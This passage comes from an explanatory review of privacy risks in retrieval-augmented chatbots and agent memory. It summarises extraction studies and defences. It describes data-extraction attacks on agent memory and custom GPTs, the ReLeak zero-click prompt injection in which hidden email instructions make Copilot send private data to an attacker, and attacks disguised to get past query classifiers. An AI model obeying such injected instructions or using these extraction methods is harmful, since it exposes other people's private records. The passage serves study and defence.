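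Most of these chatbots had few or no safeguards. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a filter on incoming queries reduced the leak from five of the six attacks to below 1% of the maximum. IKEA was one of the five, although Qi and colleagues found that a similar filter did not stop it. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacks to 200 queries, partly because more might trigger an operator's monitoring. The near-complete recovery of 1,000 dialogues took thousands of queries.

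The researchers could tell real records from invented ones by checking the answers against the store, but an outside attacker sees only fluent text and can't make that check. Di Maio and colleagues note that even the distinct chunks an attack collects may include invented material.

Copied text does not necessarily identify anyone. Twenty tokens can be just a doctor's stock greeting and some general advice. The 148 medical records that GPT-3.5 exposed in the targeted test could include some whose copied text mentioned neither the disease nor the patient. The emails are stronger evidence of personal exposure because the researchers counted identifiers directly, though many of these may be business contact details from headers and signatures.

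The counts can also understate the harm, because a relative or colleague might recognise a patient from a long account of their illness, job and family, even if the model leaves out the name.

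## Assistants that store their users' past chats

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out tasks. Many agents save each request and its response in a store called memory. When a new request comes in, the system looks up the most similar old ones and adds them to the model's context as worked examples. If all users share one memory, these examples can include other people's requests, and the model may repeat them.

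### How a past request becomes an example

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested whether an outsider can extract such requests. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) credits them with the first systematic demonstration that a black-box attacker can do so. Their description of an agent resembles the earlier formula for a RAG chatbot, with an extra step at the end:

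s = M(C ‖ R(q, D) ‖ q)

o = Execute(s)

The store D now holds pairs of earlier requests and the agent's solutions to them. The retriever returns the k pairs whose requests are most similar to the new request q, and the system places them between the standing instructions C and q. The model M then writes a solution s, which may be a short program or an action on a web page, and the agent runs it to get the result o. If the solution works, the agent may save the new pair, so the request can serve as an example for later users.

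The search is symmetric because the retriever compares the new request only with earlier requests, not with their solutions. Suppose two clinicians use the same agent, and one asks which drugs a patient received in intensive care. If the other later asks the same about a different patient, the retriever will probably include the first clinician's request among the examples. The agent's context then contains the first patient's details, although the second clinician did not ask for them.

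Extracting those details is harder from an agent than from a chatbot, because an agent doesn't always reply in text. A shopping agent, for instance, may only be able to search a website and click on things. Besides past requests, the context also contains material such as descriptions of databases and tools, and examples written by the developers. Wang and colleagues tried the kind of general request to repeat the context that works on RAG chatbots, but the health agent summarised part of its instructions and left out the stored requests. An attacker's query therefore has to single out the past requests and make them appear in an output the attacker can see.

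### What 30 queries recovered

The researchers attacked two agents that ran on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code, and RAP shops on a simulated website. Each had a memory of 200 requests drawn at random from existing datasets, so the experiment exposed no real user's chats. EHRAgent's requests were short questions about patients in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records. A language model wrote the 30 attacking queries for each agent, and the attacker knew only what the agent was for.

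| | Health records agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests retrieved per query | 4 | 3 |
| Most that 30 queries could retrieve | 120 | 90 |
| Distinct requests retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Distinct requests recovered | 50 | 26 |
| Queries that recovered everything retrieved | 83% | 87% |
| Queries that recovered at least one request | 83% | 90% |

The attack recovered a quarter of the health agent's memory and 13% of the shopping agent's. The agents revealed almost every request that the retriever returned, so the search limited the leak far more than the model did. The 30 queries could have retrieved 120 different health requests but retrieved only 55 because their results often overlapped. Nearly half of the retrieved requests in each memory came up more than once.

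The success rates are somewhat generous. The researchers ran each query up to three times, stopping once it had recovered everything retrieved, so the rate for a single try may be lower. They also counted only the users' requests and not the agents' solutions, reasoning that an attacker who has a request can easily reproduce the solution.

An attacker can't always tell which parts of the output are leaked records. In one published example, the health agent returned seven questions, but only four came from its memory. The other three were examples the developers had written into its standing instructions.

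The form of the output mattered most for the shopping agent. When queries did not specify where the requests should appear, the number of requests recovered fell from 26 to 6. For the health agent it fell only from 50 to 36, because that agent produces code, which can return text as its result and leaves the model more freedom.

The researchers also tried other models in the shopping agent. GPT-4 leaked 23 requests and Llama3-70b leaked 17. Llama3-70b never returned all three retrieved requests, but it returned at least one for 93% of the queries. It completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for the two OpenAI models. Wang and colleagues attribute its smaller leak to this poor performance, so the result is not evidence that Llama3-70b protects private information better.

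Both agents leaked more when the researchers increased the number of requests retrieved per query from one to five. In the earlier experiments with emails, retrieving more records added few exact copies. The difference may be because a model can repeat four one-sentence requests more easily than four long emails. Even so, the shopping agent left some requests out when it received four or more.

### Why matching by spelling leaked more

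The shopping agent compared requests using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which matches texts by meaning. The health agent used edit distance, which matches them by spelling. Edit distance is usually defined as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. By this measure, "fever" is closer to "fewer", at a distance of 1, than to "high temperature".

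Wang and colleagues ran both agents with both matching methods to separate the effect of the method from other differences between the agents. With 200 stored requests, the health agent leaked 50 when it matched by spelling and 20 when it matched by meaning, while the shopping agent leaked 46 and 26, respectively.

The paper doesn't directly explain the gap, but its queries suggest a reason. All 30 had the same meaning but different wording. An embedding model places texts with the same meaning close together, so these queries tended to retrieve the same few stored requests. With edit distance, a rephrased query can retrieve quite different requests because its letters and length have changed.

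Length has a particularly strong influence. For two texts a and b with lengths |a| and |b|, counted in characters,

| |a| − |b| | ≤ edit distance ≤ the larger of |a| and |b|

The lower limit holds because every extra character needs an insertion or a deletion. The upper limit holds because replacing characters one by one and then adding or deleting the rest always turns one text into the other. Suppose an attacker's query has 40 characters and the memory holds one request of 45 characters and another of 120. The distance to the shorter request is at most 45, and the distance to the longer one is at least 80. The shorter request is therefore closer, whatever the three texts are about. A longer version of the same query could retrieve the longer request instead.

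Another test by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They sent 50 queries to the shopping agent, first using simple rephrasings and then using queries adapted to the agent's matching method, assuming the attacker had worked out what it was. The adapted queries varied more in length when the agent matched by spelling, and varied in subject when it matched by meaning.

| Matching method | Distinct requests retrieved by rephrased queries | Distinct requests retrieved by adapted queries |
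|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 58 | 79 |
| Meaning | 35 | 84 |

When the queries differed in subject, matching by meaning retrieved slightly more stored requests than matching by spelling did. The apparent safety of embeddings in the main experiment therefore depended on the attacker not knowing to vary the subject. But the model repeated a smaller share of what these queries retrieved. The researchers suggest that the added words weakened the request to repeat, much as longer requests interfered with the search in the experiments on RAG chatbots.

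### How the size of the memory mattered

A larger memory leaked more requests in total but a smaller share of its contents. The table shows the number of distinct requests that 30 queries recovered from memories of different sizes. The results for matching by meaning are for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the shopping agent's original embedding model.

| Requests in memory | Health agent: spelling / meaning | Shopping agent: spelling / meaning |
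|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 / 14 | 23 / 18 |
| 100 | 43 / 20 | 36 / 24 |
| 200 | 50 / 20 | 46 / 26 |
| 300 | 51 / 23 | 56 / 30 |
| 400 | 58 / 27 | 64 / 31 |
| 500 | 59 / 24 | 63 / 34 |

When the memory of the health agent with spelling grew from 50 requests to 500, the number of leaked requests nearly doubled, but the share that leaked fell from 62% to 12%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk, which is true of the total number leaked. But a user with one request in the larger memory was less likely to have it exposed by these 30 queries.

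An attacker can recover more of a large memory by sending more queries. When the memory held 200 requests, the number recovered rose without slowing markedly as the researchers increased the queries from 10 to 50. At 50 queries, both agents leaked more than 30% of their memory when they matched queries to stored requests by spelling, and more than 10% when they matched them by meaning.

The number of leaked requests sometimes fell as the memory grew. The health agent with matching by meaning leaked 27 requests from a memory of 400 but 24 from a memory of 500, even though the larger memory included everything in the smaller one. New requests can displace old ones from the top results, and several queries may then retrieve the same new ones. The choice of embedding model had no consistent effect. Using a large RoBERTa model leaked the most health requests at every memory size, but fewer shopping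 requests than using MiniLM once the memory held 300 or more.

All these tests used a memory that did not change during the attack. In a working agent, the attacker's own queries might enter the memory. Because these queries resemble one another, later ones might retrieve earlier ones instead of other people's requests, which would reduce the leak.

### Whether users really share a memory

Wang and colleagues assume that one memory holds requests from many users. They acknowledge that separate memories would limit what an attacker could reach, but they found no standard way to add this separation to agent frameworks. A year later, *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that production systems tie each user's memory to a unique identifier, which stopped the known attacks on shared memory, though this protection also has limits. The recovery rates above therefore apply to agents without such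 separation, not to commercial assistants in general.

Some systems share memory on purpose, so that what an agent learns from one user can help another. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) points out that this is safe only if private content never reaches a part of the memory that other users can read. The paper tests this without an attacker. The researchers gave each user an invented identity, with nine pieces of identifying information that always counted as private and further facts based on a survey about privacy. They put these facts into files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application, in the agent's working folder.

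The researchers then measured how often the agent opened such a file while doing something else, and whether the facts ended up in the user's own memory or another user's. They also checked the record of the agent's work, which the system uses to write new memories. A private fact can therefore enter shared memory even if the user never typed it into a chat.

The researchers also labelled the test's survey facts according to individual people's answers, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user and not for another. A filter with one fixed list of private subjects would get some of these cases wrong.

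Keeping each user's memories separate doesn't remove every privacy problem. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's replies can still lead a user to disclose more information, even when the agent uses only that user's own history.

### Tests on custom GPTs

Wang and colleagues attacked agents they had set up themselves. Zhenting Qi and colleagues also tested a commercial product, OpenAI's custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that people can set up with their own instructions and uploaded files, then offer to others. The files are a store that the GPT can search when it answers. In tests that reflect the product as of March 2024, the team picked 25 custom GPTs from fields such as medicine, law, finance and cybersecurity, and queried them as an ordinary user with no prior knowledge of the files.

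The GPTs either refused the simple copying request that had worked on open models or returned nothing. A more elaborate request that used the GPTs' file search extracted stored text from all 25, seventeen on the first query and the other eight on the second. Each query extracted about 750 words on average.

The team then measured how much of a GPT's stored text they could recover with 100 queries. They tested two GPTs. One contained the Harry Potter novels, and the team tried to reconstruct the first book. The other was their own and contained the new Wikipedia articles from their earlier experiments.

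| Text | Length in words | Share recovered | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book | 77,000 | 41.7% | about 32,100 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 | 3.2% | about 50,400 |

The Wikipedia test recovered more text despite the much lower percentage, because that store was about 20 times as long as the book. The novel test also had an advantage because its queries covered every chapter, while the Wikipedia queries did not rely on knowledge of the contents. The Wikipedia result is better evidence of a leak from the store, because a model may reproduce a famous novel from its training data.

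These tests show that an ordinary user's queries could extract stored text from a commercial product despite its safeguards. The GPTs held uploaded files, though, so the tests don't show that one user could read another user's chats. Jiang and colleagues' later test on the same platform had a similar result. The models and safeguards have changed since then, so today's custom GPTs may respond differently.

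### Workplace assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's emails, chats and files, including the kind of private correspondence that the Enron emails stand in for. Unlike the basic RAG pipeline, it checks who is asking. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. Security experts in the article say the problem is that employees have permission to see too much.

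Suppose someone saves a list of planned redundancies in a folder that the whole company can open. Few employees would find it by browsing, but Copilot could retrieve it in response to a plain question about job cuts. The employee's own query causes the exposure, as in the experiments on RAG stores. But the underlying fault is the folder's permissions, and the employee could have opened the file without Copilot.

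Other Copilot flaws involve instructions that an attacker hides in a document or email, a technique called prompt injection. The attackers discussed so far write the query q and read the answer a in the formula for a RAG chatbot, a = M(R(q, D) ‖ q). With hidden instructions, the victim writes q, and the attacker supplies one of the records in R(q, D). A permission check does little to prevent this, because the request comes from someone who is entitled to see the data.

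*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on three zero-click attacks called ReLeak. Researchers at the security company Cato AI Labs found that an attacker only had to send an email, which the recipient did not need to open. When the recipient later made a legitimate request, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and hidden instructions in the email made it send private data to the attacker's server (*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

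Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, 2026, before Cato published them on December 3. Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and concluded that "too little progress has been made."

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* that the flaw combined three bugs and put emails and stored files at risk after a single click.

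None of these cases is a confirmed leak of strangers' dialogues through similarity search alone. The custom GPTs held files rather than dialogues, the oversharing problem depends on overly broad permissions, and ReLeak needed a malicious email in the victim's inbox. The redacted clinic answer in *ALDEN* may be such a leak, but it is weak evidence.

### Chats exposed without a retriever

Several large exposures of chatbot conversations happened without a chatbot retrieving or repeating anything. In February 2026, Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* reported that a researcher had accessed messages from more than 25 million users through an exposed database at the app Chat & Ask AI.

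In July 2026, Google's search results included conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared through public links. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports at least 200 of them, while *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports thousands.

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported that the AI platform 302.ai had left more than 144,000 chat logs in a cloud storage folder open to the public. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Investigators found no sign that criminals had copied the logs.

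## Limiting what can be retrieved

A model cannot repeat a record that never enters its context, so an operator can prevent leaks by restricting the search. The most reliable restriction depends on who is asking. In the basic pipeline, the retriever searches the whole store D for everyone. With a permission check, it searches only the part of the store that user u may read:

a = M(R(q, D_u) ‖ q)

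The login determines D_u, the set of records the system can retrieve for user u, and the wording of the query doesn't affect it. A record outside D_u therefore cannot reach the model, however someone phrases the query and however readily the model copies text.

### Checking permissions before the search

The check works best before the similarity search. In the earlier example with three dialogues, the query was closest to A, then B, then C. Suppose the visitor may read only C. If the system picks the two closest records and then removes the forbidden ones, it discards both A and B and has nothing left. If it filters first, it compares the query only with C and returns C.

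Under per-user isolation, the strictest version, D_u holds only the user's own records. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add a public section that everyone can search. They ran seven extraction attacks against this design, including DGEA, RAG-Thief and the attacks from Zeng and colleagues and Di Maio and colleagues. No private text leaked from any of the four stores tested, which included the Enron emails and the HealthCareMagic dialogues. This follows from the design, because the attacker could not log in as the victim and the search therefore covered only public records. The test confirms that the system enforces its access rule, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has stolen a password.

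The same rule keeps other users' queries from reaching an AI assistant's memories, but *Isolated but Exposed* found that isolated memory can still leak through outside tools the assistant calls.

Organisations often need something between full isolation and a fully shared store. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), from the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities (DSK), describes two established measures. Tenant separation keeps the data of different organisations or departments apart. A system of roles gives each employee access to the parts of the store that their task requires. Someone who uses the chatbot for several purposes needs a separate role for each, and the operator must ensure that the right one is active before the query. Operators cannot similarly control which users may see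 which facts from a language model's training data.

Tenant separation alone would not prevent the leaks in the experiments. If a clinic is one tenant, all its patients share a store, and one patient's question can still retrieve another's dialogue. BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, says that with strict tenant separation and suitable settings, operators need not worry about disclosure to other users of the same language model. That reassurance makes sense only for disclosure to people outside the tenant.

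Researchers have paid less attention to permissions than to redaction. Bodea and colleagues scored the protections in the 72 papers they reviewed from 0 to 1 for relevance and maturity. Access control to the vector database scored 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. The review found much less work on keeping records from unauthorised staff than on keeping personal details from the chatbot's users. Permissions also have to be set correctly, as shown by the Copilot cases in which folders were open to too many people.

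Per-user isolation doesn't suit a store whose records are meant to be shared. If a medical chatbot answers new patients by drawing on old patients' dialogues, isolation would leave it with nothing to search for a new patient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict in recommendation systems, which need to compare content from different users. Blocking suspicious users can't replace isolation, because an attacker's queries can look just like a patient's. The operator of a shared store therefore has to limit which records match a query, or change the records.

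### What a similarity threshold blocks

A similarity threshold applies to everyone equally, so an operator can use it with a shared store. Zeng and colleagues tested one by setting a maximum distance between the query and a record. To measure how this affected ordinary users, they held back 1% of the medical dialogues, sent the patients' messages from 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and used ROUGE-L to compare its answers with the doctors' replies.

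| Maximum distance | Dialogues retrieved by random text | Dialogues retrieved by disease questions | Leaked records about the named disease | Answer quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 236 | 122 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 172 | 236 | 118 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 236 | 127 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 236 | 112 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 127 | 73 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| No retrieval | – | – | – | 0.10 |

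A relevance threshold of 0.6 removed 96% of the dialogues retrieved by random text but none of those retrieved by questions about diseases. For the disease questions, the drop in leaked records from 122 to 112 is probably noise, since the count rose to 127 at a threshold of 0.8 with the same number of dialogues retrieved. A threshold blocks generic queries but lets closely matching ones through because it filters records by relevance and doesn't check who is asking.

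By these figures, 0.4 is a better setting than 0.6. It blocked random text completely and cut the targeted leak by 40%, while answer quality was only 8% lower than with no limit. But it also kept out nearly half of the dialogues that disease questions would have retrieved, and real patients ask such questions too. The quality score may not reflect this loss because the test used patients' full messages, which probably resemble stored dialogues more closely than a short question does.

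The score of 0.27 at a limit of 0.2 is surprisingly high. For embeddings of length 1, that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a record would have to be almost identical to the message to pass. The collection may contain near-copies of some dialogues, which could explain the score. ROUGE-L also measures shared wording, so part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.10 could come from repeating the doctors' stock phrases rather than from better advice.

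The threshold worked better on the emails, where the targeted queries were everyday phrases rather than questions about a subject. A threshold of 0.6 reduced the number of emails these phrases retrieved by 88%, but the number of leaked identifiers by only 72%, from 116 to 33. The emails closest to the queries evidently contained the most contact details.

This protection seemed to do little harm to output quality. For the emails, Zeng and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better, and 1 is perfect). Perplexity was 1.20 with no limit, 1.14 with limits from 1.0 down to 0.4, and 1.38 without retrieval. The researchers conclude that a threshold trades usefulness for privacy, but the email figures show hardly any trade-off. However, the test queries were the first 50 tokens of real emails, so the limit might reduce quality more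 for people with shorter or vaguer queries.

Qi and colleagues tested a threshold against six attacks. The table shows the share of returned records that were distinct, averaged over four stores.

| Type of query | No defence | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Matched to encyclopedia sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
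| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold cut the scores of the first four attacks by 45% to 61% but had little effect on CopyBreak, whose sentences relate to the store's contents. The medical dialogues showed the same pattern.

The threshold could have raised IKEA's score even while reducing the number of records it retrieved, because the score is the number of distinct records divided by the total retrieved, and a threshold lowers both. Suppose 100 queries return 300 records, of which 75 are distinct, for a score of 25%. If a threshold reduces this to 180 records, of which 56 are distinct, the score rises to 31%.

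In the tests with Chinese and Vietnamese medical records, the threshold cut DGEA's score from 51% to 29% on the Chinese store and halved it on the Vietnamese one. But it hardly affected random tokens, whose score stayed at about 15% on the Chinese store and 7.5% on the Vietnamese one. These tests used a multilingual embedding model, which apparently placed the random strings close enough to real records to pass the threshold. So an operator can't assume that a meaningless query will always be far from the stored records.

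An operator also cannot copy a threshold from another system, because embedding models score unrelated texts differently. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, nearly every attack in Qi and colleagues' tests retrieved almost nothing. In Zeng and colleagues' medical test, the equivalent maximum distance of 1.0 excluded only 6 of the 178 dialogues retrieved by random text. Raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0.3 to 0.7 also greatly reduced recall, the share of relevant records that the search finds. Zeng and colleagues advise operators to choose the threshold by attacking their own system.

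### Re-ranking

Many RAG systems use a second model to score the retrieved records against the query and put the most relevant first. Zeng and colleagues found that this re-ranking made almost no difference to leaks, though they had suspected it might reduce them by focusing the language model on relevant text.

| Store and type of query | Leak measured | Without re-ranking | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
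| Medical dialogues, random text | Queries with exact copying | 107 | 109 |
| Medical dialogues, disease questions | Records about the disease | 89 | 98 |
| Emails, random text | Queries with exact copying | 54 | 38 |
| Emails, everyday phrases | Personal identifiers | 100 | 86 |

The system retrieved two records per query and passed both to the model, so re-ranking could only change their order. The drop from 54 to 38 is weak evidence of an effect, because the count also varied widely between other runs without re-ranking, some of them at different temperature settings. One of those runs produced 39 such queries and another produced 85.

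A re-ranker has more influence if the system retrieves extra records and keeps only the best. In the original tests of IKEA, for example, the system retrieved 16 records and kept 4. But the re-ranker still selects by relevance, so a question about a disease would bring up dialogues about that disease.

### Removing identifiers or replacing the records

An operator can also make the records less sensitive by removing names, phone numbers and addresses before indexing. Nobody can then extract these details from the store, including employees and thieves who copy the database. Bodea and colleagues gave this kind of anonymisation the highest relevance score for protecting stored data, 0.77, but a maturity score of only 0.23.

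Software has to find every identifier first, and some are easy to overlook. The Bavarian guide warns that Word and PDF files regularly contain authors' names in their metadata. The first name that survived in the HealthCareMagic dialogues is another example.

Removing identifiers also doesn't always make a person unrecognisable. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, point out that whole sentences or paragraphs can be private, so masking individual words isn't enough. If a dialogue describes the rare illness and divorce of a village's only vet, masking names and phone numbers would not hide the patient's identity.

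How much redaction reduces a chatbot's usefulness depends on the chatbot's purpose. General medical advice rarely requires a patient's name, but an email assistant may need a redacted phone number. Some systems also need personal details to find the right record. For these systems, Bodea and colleagues suggest that the operator could apply the protection after retrieval instead, though the private text would then remain in the store.

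A further step is to have the chatbot search only synthetic dialogues, which a language model writes based on the real ones. If nothing in the synthetic dialogues can be traced to a patient, even a complete copy of the store exposes nobody. But the model works from the originals and may carry over a name or an unusual combination of facts. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and Zhang that found synthetic data alone does not fully prevent leakage.

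Producing synthetic records for a large store also takes a lot of computing, and Yao and colleagues note that such methods often require extra checks or training. A synthetic dialogue might also lose the detail that made the original useful, or introduce a medical error. It can't replace a patient's file, because a doctor looking up a patient's history needs the real record. Bodea and colleagues gave synthetic data a maturity score of 0.67, well above the score for access control, but based it on a single paper.

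### Encrypted and projected embeddings

Encryption protects stored records from people who get hold of the database without the key. Zhou and colleagues encrypt both the text and the embeddings. When a user logs in and sends a query, the system decrypts that user's records and runs an ordinary similarity search over them and the public records.

In one version of their design, the records form a chain. The system computes each record's key from the previous one with a function that is practically impossible to reverse:

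key₂ = f(key₁), key₃ = f(key₂), and so on

A thief who obtains key₃ can't work back to key₂, so the first two records stay secret. But the thief can compute key₄ and every later key, so the rest of the chain is exposed. The system also has to decrypt the chain record by record before it can search. A second version encrypts each record separately, which is faster and easier to add to existing systems.

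The security proof assumes that the attacker sees only stored data and that protected hardware guards the keys during use. It does not cover someone who is allowed to query the system. The system must decrypt a record before the model can read it, so encryption at rest would not have stopped any leak from a chatbot whose store every user can search. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, isolation blocked the extraction queries, and encryption protected the records if the database was stolen.

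Some forms of encryption let a system search data or calculate with it without decrypting it. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as difficult to scale. They would keep the records secret from the company that runs the search, but whoever receives the answer would still see any record text it contains.

Yao and colleagues change the embeddings in a different way, called random projection. They multiply every embedding by the same secret matrix R, which turns it into a shorter list of k numbers. Each entry of R is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For two embeddings x and y, the average over all such matrices is

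average of ‖Rx − Ry‖² = ‖x − y‖²

Distances therefore stay roughly the same, and the search still finds related texts. The typical error in a squared distance is √(2/k) of its value, or about 14% for k = 100, the setting in the paper. Records at nearly the same distance from a query can easily change order in the search results.

The researchers tested an ordinary RAG system with three collections. Each pair of figures below shows the result without projection, then with it. F1 measures how well answers match the correct ones, out of 100.

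| Store and model | Leak | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, GPT-2 | 217 / 3 items | – | 1.58 / 2.05 |
| Human rights court cases, Llama3-1B | 37.92% / 2.16% | 97.18 / 66.70 | 9.84 / 47.92 |
| Human rights court cases, Qwen3-4B | 21.30% / 2.05% | 97.32 / 95.43 | 1.19 / 1.19 |
| Web text, Llama3-8B | 358 / 23 items | – | 2.83 / 2.96 |

Leakage fell by at least 90% in every test. The drop in F1 score ranged from almost nothing with Qwen3-4B to nearly a third with Llama3-1B.

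These results are hard to explain. Yao and colleagues argue that projection protects privacy because a record close to the best match can take its place. But the retriever still passes that record to the model in its original wording, and in a store of medical dialogues it would be another patient's dialogue. The method would need testing on such a store before an operator could rely on it.

The tests also assume that the attacker sees only the chatbot's answers, that the matrix stays secret and that the system blocks any query sent more than ten times. They exclude attempts to reconstruct text from the embeddings, so they don't show that projection protects a stolen database.

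### What data protection authorities say

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in a RAG store. According to the Bavarian guide, embeddings usually count as personal data too, because a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about. By that reasoning, projected embeddings probably count as well, since they are designed to keep similarity search working.

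In its guidance, DSK says that an operator needs a legal basis for processing personal data in the source documents and the vector database. The operator must also check whether creating embeddings still serves the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. For example, patients write to a clinic to get treatment, so the clinic would need to check whether indexing their old correspondence for a chatbot that answers other people still serves that purpose. DSK also calls for removing or anonymising personal data that the system doesn't need.

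The authorities also see advantages in RAG. DSK considers that an operator who meets the legal requirements could process even health data this way, because the data stay in a separate store and don't become a permanent part of the model. But its examples of attacks on the store are attempts to find out whether a record is present or to plant false data. They omit extraction by ordinary queries, which is the main risk in a shared store.

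The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, commissioned *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) from an outside expert, Isabel Barbera. One of the report's three worked examples is a customer service chatbot. According to PPC Land's *Navigating the hidden risks of LLMs in modern marketing*, the report says that the risk of insufficient data protection increases when a RAG system connects a model to external knowledge bases.

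DSK also relates its guidance to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. DSK says that RAG, depending on its design, can count as one of several measures that reduce the risks of using a language model. Such measures may help to justify a system when the operator's interests would otherwise not outweigh those of the people concerned, but only if the measures go beyond what the law already requires.

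Personal data are easier to delete from a RAG store than from a language model. An operator can find and delete individual entries in a database, whereas DSK describes upholding people's rights over data inside a model as largely unsolved in practice. People can ask to see, correct or erase their personal data in the source documents, the vector database, queries and answers. Operators can also delete records automatically when a retention period ends.

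To remove a record, the operator has to delete both the database entry and the source text, or the next indexing could restore it. If the system split a dialogue into overlapping chunks, the operator has to delete every chunk. Copies may also remain in any saved answers and conversation logs that the chatbot searches.

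## Limiting what the model can say

When a chatbot has to draw on other people's records, permissions don't help, and a similarity threshold still lets relevant questions through. The operator can instead reject suspicious queries before the search, or control what the model does with the retrieved records. Controlling the model is difficult because it is supposed to use the records without disclosing them.

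### Screening queries

A second language model can check each query for signs that the user wants stored text reproduced. The system rejects those queries before the search, so no private record enters the context. Qi and colleagues tested such a classifier against six attacks. It blocked most queries from the five attacks that openly ask for a copy, but did little against the sixth, IKEA, whose queries look like ordinary questions. The classifier has only the wording to go on, and a patient and an attacker can ask about migraine in the same words.

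Zhang and colleagues built a similar classifier on GPT-4.1-mini to protect a DeepSeek-V3 chatbot that retrieved from a store of financial texts. The classifier cut the leak from 48.7% of the possible maximum to 0.2% under Di Maio and colleagues' attack, from 30.3% to 2.0% under RAG-Thief, and from 13.6% to 0.3% even under IKEA. The two studies used different classifiers and stores, which may explain their different results for IKEA. A low leak doesn't prove that a classifier is usable, because a strict one might also reject genuine questions.

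Zhang and colleagues then disguised the requests for copies as harmless tasks in two ways. With the classifier still running, the six attacks leaked between 11% and 60% of the maximum. In nine of the twelve combinations of attack and disguise, the disguised attack leaked more than the original had with no defence. The classifier had recognised the usual wording of these attacks, and it failed when the wording changed.

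*SNAPRAG* (2026) reports that a general safety classifier also failed to stop an attack on one chatbot. The classifier blocked 40.8% of the attack's queries, but the attack still recovered 50.7% of the store.

### Protective instructions

An operator can also give the model a standing instruction not to reveal private text. This takes almost no effort, but the instruction and a user's request for that text are both just text in the model's context, so the model may follow the request instead.

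In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, instructing the model to withhold raw and private information reduced copying under most attacks, often because the model refused to answer. IKEA was again the exception, because its questions led to answers with less obviously sensitive content, which triggered fewer refusals.

Zhenting Qi and colleagues had less success with a one-sentence instruction not to repeat the context. They tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the new Wikipedia articles and the copying request from their earlier experiments. They also tried a correction for position effects, both alone and with the instruction.

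| Defence | Overlap with retrieved text (ROUGE-L, out of 100) | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.9% |
| Protective instruction | 91.1 | 87.6% |
| Position correction | 71.3 | 58.0% |
| Both | 67.3 | 52.3% |

The figures in the last column probably refer to the retrieved text. The paper defines them as shares of the whole store, but that seems impossible, because recovering 89% of 1.57 million words with 230 questions would require about 6,000 new words per answer.

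The correction, a method called PINE, counters language models' tendency to give some positions in the context more weight than others. A user's request normally comes last, where it has a strong influence. PINE groups the request with the retrieved records and makes the model treat all parts of that group equally, while the operator's instructions stay outside it. The request then no longer gains influence from coming last, which may be why the protective instruction helped more with PINE than alone.

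Even with both defences, the model leaked about half the text. PINE also changes how the model computes attention, so operators who rent a model through a company's API usually can't install it. The comparison measured only leakage, so it doesn't show how PINE affects ordinary answers.

### Summarising the records first

Zeng and colleagues placed another model between the retriever and the chatbot's main model, Llama-2-7b. The added model received the query and one retrieved record at a time, and had to keep only the parts relevant to the query, or nothing if none were. One version had to leave the wording unchanged, while the other could edit it.

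| Store and type of query | Leak measured | No summary | Unedited extracts | Edited summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, random text | Distinct passages copied | 117 | 64 | 51 |
| Medical dialogues, disease questions | Records about the disease | 89 | 42 | 41 |
| Emails, random text | Distinct passages copied | 114 | 86 | 63 |
| Emails, everyday phrases | Personal identifiers | 12 | 11 | 12 |

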